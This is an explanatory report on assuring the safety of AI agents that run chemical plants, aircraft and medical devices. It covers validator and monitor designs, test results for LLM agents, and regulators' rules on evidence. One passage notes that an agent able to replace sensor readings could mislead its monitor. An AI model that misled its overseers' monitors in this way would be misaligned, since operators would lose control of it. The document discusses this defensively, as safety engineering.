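Several studies from 2026 apply this separation to language models that help a chemical plant recover from faults. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The model reads about the fault and proposes an action, which a separate validator accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the model gets the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a fallback designed by engineers takes over.

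The validator can apply fixed rules or run a simulation. Rules quickly catch a command to a valve that doesn't exist, but they may allow a temperature target that the cooling system can't reach. A simulation would catch that mistake, but it takes longer and covers only faults that someone has modelled.

The same researchers tested the procedure on two simulated units in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026). The first was a mixing unit with four tanks and two pumps. They ran each of five faults ten times. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. GPT-4o-mini sometimes switched on a degraded pump that it should have bypassed, and sometimes bypassed a working one.

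The other unit was a reactor with three possible faults. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When the cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs, and the explanations it got after rejections did not help it succeed in any of the other six. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even if the reactor kept running, so the failures show how often the model was unhelpful, not how often it caused an accident.

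Fixed checks can be effective even when the model often proposes unsafe actions. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) tested such checks on 50 model runs. Depending on the scenario, 10% to 70% of the runs included unsafe proposals. The checks compared each proposal with the plant's piping diagram and a list of forbidden actions, and caught every violation of the kinds they covered. An action that was dangerous for some other reason could still have passed.

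In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) gave each language model one control loop in a dairy barn's ventilation system and used fixed rules to settle every conflict between limits, regardless of the models' output.

Vyas and Mercangöz made the most detailed comparison of checks, using their simulated acetone plant. They ran 20 scenarios with up to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a leak or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. The table shows how many ended in a stop with each model and type of check. The model acted only on new events, except in the column marked "repeated", where it could decide again every five minutes while a fault lasted.

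| Check on the model's proposals | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the command is valid | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

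Even the unchecked agents prevented many stops. The rules helped the smallest model most, perhaps partly because they made it fill in a structured form that guided it to a useful action. Having a model review its own proposals was the least reliable check, probably because the reviewer shares the proposer's mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are also small by current standards.

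In one scenario, the unchecked GPT-5 nano made a leak in a drum worse. It lowered the drum's target level, so the plant drew out more liquid and stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without an agent. With the simulation check, the agent instead reduced the plant's throughput and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

The results also depend on two generous assumptions. The checking simulation was an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the model and the check were working. One of the pump failures would have stopped the plant within 6.9 minutes. Mistral with the simulation check averaged 6.75 minutes per decision, and in a separate test the plant's monitoring took two minutes to confirm this fault, so in real time the response would probably have come too late.

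Such checks are hard to compare across plants because each study uses its own. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for recording and evaluating the actions that language models suggest.

### When the agent keeps triggering the safety system

Most of the acetone plant's stops happened because the safety system worked as intended. The number of stops still matters, because the protection a safety system gives depends on how often the plant needs it.

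Suppose a plant needs its safety system once in ten years, and the system fails one time in 1,000:

0.1 demands a year × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁴ accidents a year

Then the owner installs an agent that triggers the system every week. The same multiplication now overestimates the accident rate, at 52 × 1/1,000 = 0.052 a year, or one every 19 years, because the 1-in-1,000 chance of failure is usually not independent from one demand to the next.

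A typical dangerous failure is a valve that has stuck open without anyone noticing. If staff test the system once a year, such a failure stays hidden for six months on average. For the system to be out of order one-thousandth of the time, hidden failures must therefore occur at a rate of

(1/1,000) ÷ 0.5 years = 2 × 10⁻³ a year, or one every 500 years

If the plant needs the system only once in ten years, staff will probably find the stuck valve at the next test, before the plant needs it. But if the agent triggers the system every week, the next demand almost always comes before the next test, so nearly every hidden failure leads to an accident. The accident rate therefore approaches the safety system's failure rate of 2 × 10⁻³ a year, which is twenty times the original accident rate. The simple multiplication gives a higher figure, 0.052, because a valve stuck for six months would meet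 26 weekly demands, and it counts an accident for each. The first accident would reveal the fault.

If demands come at random, with D a year on average, and staff test the system every T years, the general formula is

accidents a year = failure rate × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ DT]

| Average demands on the safety system | Accidents a year, with yearly tests |
|---|---|
| One in ten years | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
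| One a year | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One a month | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| One a week | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

With weekly demands, monthly tests would reduce the accident rate only to about 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year, because most failures would still be followed by a demand before the next test. Reducing the demands works better. A filter that blocked 99% of the agent's dangerous commands would cut demands to about one every two years and accidents to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

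The calculation covers equipment that wears out or sticks, but a safety system can also have a design fault that makes it mishandle certain situations. Yearly tests may never include those situations, and an agent that acts in unfamiliar ways could create them more often than the designers expected. If one in 1,000 of the agent's weekly demands involved such a situation, the earlier rate of 0.052 accidents a year would be correct, at least until someone found the fault.

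An agent can also make the safety system act less often, as most agents did in the acetone plant. The owner therefore needs to count the safety system's actions before and after installing an agent. A rise in that number is an early warning, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Shared sensors

Adding safety layers reduces risk much less if the layers can fail together. Suppose two pressure sensors each fail one time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a blocked pipe, they fail together about one time in 20,000, or 50 times as often. The simulated acetone plant avoids this problem because its safety functions always receive the true pressure, which no sensor in a real plant can guarantee.

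Auto GCAS depends on GPS as well as its terrain map, according to AFRL. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed off South Korea in bad weather after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* says the failure took out the main flight and navigation instruments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the backup also failed and the pilot ejected safely. Neither account mentions Auto GCAS, but a failure like this could simultaneously disorient a pilot and deprive Auto GCAS of its data.

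An agent that can replace sensor readings, as Honeywell's can, could mislead a monitor that relies on those readings. Giving the monitor its own sensors costs more but prevents the agent from misleading it in this way.

### Tasks with no simple safe state

Every monitor needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. For an F-16 about to hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always right, and the pilot can take over again within seconds. In chemical plants, the safe action is often to stop only part of the process. The acetone plant's reaction absorbs heat, so the feed helps to keep the reactor cool. When the pressure first gets too high, the safety system therefore shuts off the heating but keeps the feed flowing.

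Surgery is much harder because stopping is not always safe. If the robot that removes gallbladders can't determine how to proceed before it has placed a clip, it can withdraw its tools and wait for a surgeon. But if it has cut an artery and a clip slips off, stopping would let the patient bleed. Nobody has the simple, trusted controller that a Simplex design would need to control the bleeding.

A monitor can still enforce simple limits, such as keeping a tool away from the base of the skull. Designers can also divide an operation into steps with safe pauses between them. For steps where pausing is dangerous, a surgeon has to be ready to take over, or the evidence has to cover the learned system itself.

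### The cost of caution

A monitor that acts too early also causes losses. If the reactor's switch acted at 85 °C instead of 94.5 °C, the learned controller could never use the hottest part of the safe range, which might be where the process works best. False alarms are a problem too. Parham (2026), writing for a company that sells process-safety software, says safety systems have reduced incidents but caused more unnecessary shutdowns. Restarting a plant can also be dangerous, as it was at Texas City.

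In the acetone plant, a check could also reject an action that would have helped. With Qwen3 8B, there were eight stops with the rules and seven without them. The difference may be chance, but it shows why the number of blocked commands is a poor measure of a monitor, since one that blocked every command would score perfectly and make the agent useless.

Better models of the equipment allow narrower margins. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to act because it calculates the aircraft's path and the height it needs to recover. Better models also make the monitor more complicated and harder to prove correct, so designers have to weigh the performance gained against the extra difficulty.

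### People as monitors

A company might prefer a human monitor because people can recognize problems that nobody put in a specification, but they may notice those problems too late. On the night of December 8, 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan was dealing with a GPS fault when he entered cloud and became disoriented. The aircraft's steepest angle was straight down and its top speed was 600 knots, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021). At that speed and angle, it would fall 1,000 m in just over three seconds. The pilot died without trying to eject. The board's president blamed the crash on the pilot's failure to recover from the disorientation, and listed fixation and the degraded GPS as contributing factors.

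That pilot was flying the aircraft himself, whereas someone watching software fly has to notice a mistake, decide that it is a mistake and take control. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes flight tests of AI-capable F-16s with a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. This is a sensible precaution in a test, but near the ground the supervisor may not have time to intervene.

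Control-room operators usually have more time, but they can get too many alarms at once. In the acetone plant, one equipment fault can set off several of the 22 alarms, and the operator has to work out which one points to the cause. False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. If an agent's monitor sent 50 alerts a day and one in 1,000 was serious, an operator would see a serious alert about every 20 days, among nearly 1,000 that weren't.

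People are more useful for decisions that can wait. In four of the acetone plant's scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The agent's best option was to call for help. An automatic system can stop such a plant within minutes, and the operators can then take as long as they need to find the fault and decide whether to restart.

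## What regulators accept as evidence

A company that wants an AI agent to run a reactor, dose a patient or steer an aircraft usually has to persuade somebody outside the design team that the agent is safe. Most regulators accept a disciplined development process, plus testing, in place of a failure rate that nobody can measure. None requires a mathematical proof or the 342,000 years of testing that aviation's strictest target implies.

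| | Chemical plants | Medical devices (US) | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Mainly the owner, with an independent assessor | The FDA, before sale | EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or another authority, before flight |
| What sets the demands | Safety integrity level, 1 to 4 | Device class, I to III | Design assurance level, E to A |
| Mathematical proof | Recommended at higher levels | Allowed | Allowed in place of some tests |
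| A changed model | The owner reviews the change | A new submission, or a plan agreed beforehand | New evidence for each version |

### Who has to be persuaded

In aviation, a government authority decides whether to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. Under the policy in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a company that adds AI to a certified aircraft needs a new certification for it. The designer is responsible for what the system does.

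In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that the European regulator, EASA, started by writing standards, while the American regulator, the FAA, started with real applications. When a company brings the FAA something new, the two agree on what evidence that project needs and record it in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, went through this process with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it because a bad recommendation does little harm and the pilot still decides. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended conditions, an account of the training data and method, and test results. The FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could satisfy its existing rules.

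An American refinery needs no comparable approval. Under the federal process-safety rule, the owner must analyse hazards and follow good engineering practice, which in this field usually means IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants. Government inspectors may check later. IEC 61511 requires a team with at least one senior person from outside the design project to assess safety before hazardous material enters the plant. IEC 61508 specifies more independence for higher-stakes functions, from a different person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. But these assessments concern the safety functions. A refinery could start using an agent that only adjusts set points without any official having looked at it, whereas a network that only suggests altitudes needed an agreement with the FAA.

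Official advice partly fills this gap. In the nine-agency guidance announced on December 3, 2025 (NSA, 2025), CISA and ASD's ACSC warn against letting language models make safety decisions and tell owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before considering AI. They want owners to test AI on separate equipment first, limit its active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and set thresholds for returning to conventional control. They also concede that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than plants. The guidance isn't binding, but an owner who ignored it would be in an awkward position after an accident.

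Europe is moving towards more outside checking. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. Manufacturers of most other machines can still declare conformity themselves. The quoted phrase better describes a system that keeps learning after sale than one whose training ended before it, so manufacturers may dispute which of their products the requirement covers.

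The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need independent assessment. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to AI in such products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest.

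The FDA reviews most medical devices that could do serious harm before a company may sell them. It judges each device for a stated use, so a company with clearance for software that displays anatomy can't simply let that software start moving an instrument.

### How the demands rise with possible harm

Aviation has the most explicit scale. Engineers work out the worst effect a failure could have, and this sets the design assurance level. For software, that level determines how many objectives of the standard DO-178C the developers must meet.

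| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The last column is easier to see with the storage tank. Suppose its circuit runs a program with one rule:

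close the valve if (reading ≥ 9.3 m) or (someone presses the stop button)

At level C, one test that closes the valve is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B needs a second test in which the valve stays open. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: a low reading with no button, a high reading with no button, and a low reading with the button. The third test would catch a mistake in how the program handles the button, which the level C test might miss.

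In a neural network, every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Developers could then meet one of the strictest requirements for ordinary software and learn almost nothing about the network.

The level also depends on who could get hurt. FAA policy suggests level D may be enough for a system whose failure could make a small drone lose control, whereas the same failure in an airliner would be catastrophic. The FAA wants companies to gain experience on drones and experimental aircraft first.

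IEC 61508 works in a similar way. Its numerical targets apply to the whole safety function, and engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor will fail from records of similar parts. They have no such records for newly written software, so the standard lists techniques for specifying, designing and checking it, and grades each technique for each SIL.

For the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 takes a different approach, which suits agents rather well. Unless the owner builds that system to the standard, the safety analysis may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour:

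10⁻⁵ × 8,760 hours = 0.088 a year, or one dangerous failure every 11.4 years

The rule caps how good an owner may assume an agent is. The owner can't justify a weaker safety function by citing a supplier's belief that its agent is a hundred times better. The cap doesn't establish that the agent is even that good, so if the agent triggers the safety system every week, the owner has to count every one of those events.

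The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by their risk and by how well regulators know that type of device. Class I includes bandages. Class II includes most infusion pumps, whose makers usually have to show that a new model is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Class III includes implanted pacemakers and other devices that need their own scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from clinical trials. A device doesn't move up a class just because it contains a neural network.

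Regulators can also lower their demands, as the FDA did with automated insulin systems. In 2016 it approved the first system that adjusts the background flow of insulin automatically, as a class III device. Three years later it put a newer kind of insulin controller in the less strict class II, with special requirements for testing and for communication with other devices. By then regulators knew a good deal about what can go wrong with such systems.

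In 2023 the FDA also issued guidance for devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. The agency asks manufacturers to consider what happens when a sensor drops out or a patient responds unusually, and to design a fallback mode. The guidance also covers human problems, such as staff losing track of what the device is doing. Manufacturers can use simulated patients for part of the evidence if they show that the simulation is good enough for the purpose.

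### Where learned systems may go

Plant standards long discouraged AI inside the safety system. A table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only that technique, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI, and engineers may still use the technique if they justify the choice to their assessor. The table also predates the neural networks that companies now propose to use. Some other standards explicitly forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report was an early attempt to replace blanket advice with advice that distinguishes between cases.

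The report covers three uses of AI. For a reactor with an automatic shutdown, they would be:

- A neural network inside the shutdown system decides when the reactor is in danger.
- An agent runs the reactor, and a conventional shutdown system protects against its mistakes.
- Engineers use AI to help design or write the shutdown system, which then runs without it.

These three cases need quite different evidence. In the second, most of the evidence can concern the shutdown system, which engineers know how to assess. In the third, they can check the finished program like any other. The first is the hardest to assess, because a wrong output from the network could leave the reactor unprotected. ISO/IEC therefore also sort AI techniques by how far existing safety standards can deal with them, and combine this with the type of use to rank the risk roughly.

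A technical report can inform engineers but sets no requirements. A follow-up series, TS 22440, is meant to go further. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the series' second part as guidance on the same three uses, written jointly by the international committees for AI and for functional safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until such documents are final, an engineer who wants to use a network inside a safety function has to justify it to an assessor who has little to judge it against.

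Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept no machine learning in software or hardware at levels A or B, the levels for the most severe failures. EASA also limits early approvals to networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. It doesn't require less evidence for a network just because the network is part of a larger system, so a developer can't assume that adding a safety monitor will reduce the evidence needed, although that is the main attraction of a monitor in a chemical plant.

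The planned industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, sets the same limit. Aviation engineers on both sides of the Atlantic have been writing it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) states that the first edition may not be used for functions above level C. That edition would also exclude the agents that flew the X-62A, even for low-stakes functions, because they were trained by reinforcement learning.

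This standard is not yet published. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. The committee next meets on December 7. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025, responds to the AI Act's section on high-risk systems. EASA intends it to maintain aviation's present level of safety. It sets general standards for AI that assists people (Level 1 on EASA's scale of automation) or works with them (Level 2). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal, which is to apply the standards to particular parts of aviation,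 was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

EASA's concept paper of June 2026 extends to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems that may run with no human present. EASA took comments on it until August 12. Concept papers are not law, and the previous one, from March 2024, states that it is not definitive guidance. But EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so applicants have good reason to follow it even before a law exists.

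EASA's automation levels describe how much a system does without a human, while design assurance levels reflect how much harm its failure could cause. A Level 1 assistant that reads out the wrong runway could contribute to a catastrophe, while a Level 3 system that adjusts cabin lighting on its own could do little harm. The amount of evidence should depend on both. EASA also considers whether anyone checks the output. If someone fully and independently verifies everything an AI design tool produces, the tool itself may not need formal qualification.

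Medical regulators have accepted learned systems much faster than aviation regulators have. The FDA has authorized well over a thousand devices that use AI, most of which analyse medical images. The difference is partly reasonable, because a patient who accepts the risk of a device also gets its benefit, and an error usually harms one person instead of a planeload. A doctor also normally reviews the scan, but this justification is weakest for devices that act by themselves, such as an insulin pump at night.

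### Proof is welcome but optional

IEC 61508 recommends formal mathematical proof for checking software at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and "highly recommends" it at SIL 4, but does not make it compulsory. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why to its assessor. Very few plants need SIL 4 functions, so most engineers never have to justify leaving out formal proof.

In aviation, a supplement to DO-178C called DO-333 lets developers replace certain reviews and tests with proofs. They have to show that the method never declares a false property true, and justify every assumption. They must still run tests on the actual aircraft computer. Airbus used proofs instead of some small-scale tests for the A380 before the supplement existed, partly because a computer can repeat a proof after every edit, which may be cheaper than redoing the tests.

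The FDA doesn't require proofs either. For infusion pumps, it recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case, like the ones Waymo uses for its software releases. A proof that the pump obeys its 10 ml limit would fit well into a safety case.

These rules mostly treat proof as one kind of evidence among several, which seems right because a proof depends so heavily on its assumptions. But none of the regulators demands a proof even where one could reasonably do so, when the property is simple and the component is small, as with the tank's circuit or the pump's limit.

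### When the model changes

A more pressing problem for agents is that suppliers keep changing them. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. A company may collect data in flight and use it to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often companies can update. It expects methods for assuring systems that learn in flight to remain a research topic for years, because no one can examine each version when the system keeps producing new ones.

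EASA is equally cautious about the computer that runs the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that changing the hardware or software platform requires a fresh analysis of which evidence still holds. A network might give slightly different answers on another chip, so the approval doesn't carry over automatically.

Since a change in the law in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to send the FDA a plan for future changes along with a device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Any change outside the plan may need a new one.

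For example, the maker of an insulin controller might plan to retrain its glucose forecast once a year. It would promise to release a new version only if the forecast was at least as accurate as the previous one on a fixed set of patient records, and if simulated patients spent no more time with dangerously low glucose than before. The FDA would approve this plan before any of the retrained versions existed.

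This is sensible for small improvements, but a fixed test gets weaker each time a company uses it. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company trains ten unsafe versions one after another:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A good plan therefore needs fresh test data or a limit on the number of attempts. It also needs a way to detect problems after release.

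The US process-safety rule requires a plant's owner to review any change to equipment, technology or procedures that is more than a like-for-like replacement. A new language model would be hard to justify as like-for-like. But the owner can review only the changes it knows about, and a supplier may update a model on its own servers without telling the owner. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to use the contract to require suppliers to say where a model comes from and where it runs, and to tell owners if they discover that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also advise that owners be able to switch AI features off.

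Continuous learning is also a problem in plants. ISO/IEC warn that it undermines verification because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Training on ordinary operation can make this worse. There are thousands of ordinary days for every emergency, so the system may get better at routine operation but lose its ability to handle emergencies.

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a company takes on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies a machine after its sale, including by changing software, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protection. A factory that retrained a robot's safety function might therefore have to get it assessed again.

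### Process in place of a measured rate

Software developers don't have to show that their program meets aviation's 10⁻⁹ failure-rate target. For Level A under DO-178C, they have to meet 71 objectives, which include tracing each requirement to the code, reviewing and testing the code, and having somebody else check much of the work. DO-178C states that a software level implies no failure rate, and when engineers add up the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, they usually include no number for the software.

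Regulators have thus kept the high targets but stopped asking for experimental proof that software meets them, one of the two choices that Butler and Finelli found unappealing. IEC 61508 takes much the same approach to software in safety functions, using tables of techniques. In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA accepts that nobody can test most programs exhaustively and relies on the whole development process for confidence. In February 2026, the FDA also revised its rules for manufacturers' quality systems, basing them on ISO 13485, the international standard for how a company designs, checks and changes its products.

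Medicine does add something that the other sectors mostly lack, which is trials on the people at risk. But these also fall far short of measuring rare failures. The main trial of the insulin system approved in 2016 followed 124 people for 12,389 patient-days, and none of them had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The usual bound gives

12,389 ÷ 3 ≈ 4,130 days, or 11.3 years

The trial showed with 95% confidence that such episodes happen less than once in 11.3 years of use. This limit is useful because people who manage insulin by hand have these episodes fairly often. But if 300,000 people used the system, the trial alone could not rule out about 26,500 episodes a year. For rarer episodes, the FDA relied on the engineering evidence and on reports after release.

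The obvious objection to this arrangement is that nobody has shown it works. Meeting 71 objectives takes hard work, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. No one has run an experiment in which some airlines fly level A software and others fly software from a looser process, and nobody will. Level A adds two objectives, some additional independence and more thorough tests to level B, while the limit on the failure rate is a hundred times stricter for a catastrophic failure than for a hazardous one. It is very unlikely that the extra work makes software exactly a hundred times more reliable.

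Aviation's supporters can point to the record, and it is stronger evidence than the critics sometimes allow. Assuming that the world's airliners fly about 60 million hours a year, the overall limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for catastrophic system failures would allow

60,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 6 accidents a year

In most years, system failures cause far fewer airliner crashes than the overall limit allows, so the fleet has met that limit while relying on process evidence for its software. Checking the limit for a single type of failure is harder. Ten years of flying by the whole fleet without one such failure would show only that the rate was below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is five times the limit.

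Aviation's safety record doesn't show which part of the system is responsible for it. The FAA attributes it to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks in service. Aircraft also have backups and trained pilots, and investigators publish what they learn from accidents. A chemical company that copied the paperwork of DO-178C without the rest of this system might gain much less safety. Makers of medical devices also follow standards for software development, but they have still had to recall dozens of AI devices.

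Another limit of checking software against its requirements is that the requirements can be wrong. MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, did what its requirements specified. The mistakes were in those requirements and in the assumptions about how pilots would respond, so such a check could have passed MCAS at any assurance level.

### Does the record carry over to learned systems?

The process itself has to change for agents. With ordinary software, an engineer can start from a requirement such as "close the valve at 9.3 m", find the lines of code that meet it, and check that there is no other code. The FAA explains that machine learning breaks this link between requirements and code. The thousands of weights in a network don't correspond to separate requirements, so nobody can check them off one by one. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that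 assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

European regulators and ED-324 replace some of the lost checks with "learning assurance". Developers have to show that their data cover the conditions of use, that the labels are right, and that the network performs well on data it has not seen. They must then show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. The approach is plausible, and much of it is good practice, but the decades of safe flying were achieved under the old process. The new process has almost no record, and none at levels A and B, where a failure could kill people.

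According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on how developers produce a network instead of on the finished network. The agency would like developers to set requirements for measurable features of the network and then show that the installed version meets them. These features include the size of the network's errors, how complete the data are, how much confidence each output deserves, and what the network does outside its intended conditions.

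Sensitivity, or how much the output moves when an input changes slightly, is another of these. Suppose a network like the one from Collins recommends 36,000 feet for an aircraft of 70 tonnes and 29,000 feet for one of 70.1 tonnes. Both answers might be within the permitted error on average, but such a jump would suggest the network has learned something odd. A developer can look for jumps like this, and for a small network a verifier may be able to prove there are none.

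The FAA's approach seems better suited to networks, since two teams could follow the same process and produce networks that fail in different places. But average errors and tests on sample data can still support only a claim about frequent mistakes. That is enough for altitude advice at level D, but level A would require a claim about mistakes too rare to appear in any sample.

One alternative is to organise the evidence as an argument. The FAA and NASA have been exploring three "overarching properties" that any safe product should have. Roughly, the designers must have defined the right behaviour, the product must behave as they defined it, and anything else in the product must do no unacceptable harm. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this on an imaginary level A system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. In that system, three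 cameras film the runway after touchdown, neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and an autopilot steers it straight.

The study found the approach promising, after an earlier trial on a level D example. It helps by requiring engineers to connect a fact about a network, such as its accuracy in particular conditions, with a specific danger to the aircraft. But the argument still depends on the quality of its evidence, and the third property is the hardest to support because nobody can list everything a network might do that its designers didn't intend. The FAA paid for the study but has not adopted it as policy.

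In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published two years later, still recommended developing new standards and certification processes for AI. The delay does harm if a learned system could have prevented accidents in the meantime. It also leaves developers without a settled answer from either authority on what evidence would be enough for a network that could crash an airliner.

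Starting with harmless functions will help, though perhaps less than regulators hope. Engineers would learn from ten million hours of altitude advice how networks age, how pilots use them and which paperwork is unnecessary, but they would learn little about the failure rate of a different network that lands the aircraft. Pilots may not notice some of the bad advice, since a slightly wasteful altitude looks much like a good one. Companies that want this experience to count as evidence later will need to record the network's mistakes from the start, including harmless ones.

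## How designers and regulators weigh certainty against cost

Engineers can nearly always gain a little more certainty by running another test, proving another property or hiring another reviewer. Regulators and companies mostly use one of three rules to decide when to stop, and the rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same plant.

### Three decision rules

British employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In 1949 the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that this test is weighted towards safety, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth.

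The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decides case by case how far the cost of a safety measure may exceed its benefits. As a rule of thumb, it accepts costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the rule to a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that could kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing the risk would be worth £9,283 in avoided casualties, so with a factor of 10 the owner might have to spend about £93,000. The amount is small for 20 lives because the explosion will almost certainly never happen.

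The example uses prices from 2003, when HSE valued preventing a death at £1.34 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2.26 million.

US agencies generally use ordinary cost-benefit analysis when they write safety regulations, and look for benefits that exceed the costs. This requires a "value of a statistical life", which the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets at $14.2 million. The figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and is not the price of any particular person. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

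The British value is only about $3 million, but the disproportion factor makes up much of the difference. A British employer might have to spend $9 million per expected life saved with a factor of 3, and $30 million with a factor of 10.

The third rule is a fixed target, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A company that misses the target has to improve its design whatever the cost, and one that meets it can stop, even if further improvement would be cheap. The rule sometimes wastes money, but a company can't escape it by claiming that the benefits are small.

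In practice, regulators combine the rules. HSE doesn't let employers use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice. When a new technology has no established practice of its own, HSE expects employers to follow existing practice as far as possible, then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. This will often apply to owners who install AI agents.

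### One plant or a hundred

Suppose verifying an agent costs $5 million and, for 20 years, cuts the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented.

expected lives saved = 10 × (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × 20 = 0.018

value at $14 million a life = 0.018 × $14 million ≈ $0.25 million

The verification costs 20 times its benefit, so it fails the American test and even a tenfold disproportion test. But if one verification covers 100 plants running the same agent, it saves 1.8 lives, worth about $25 million, and passes both tests.

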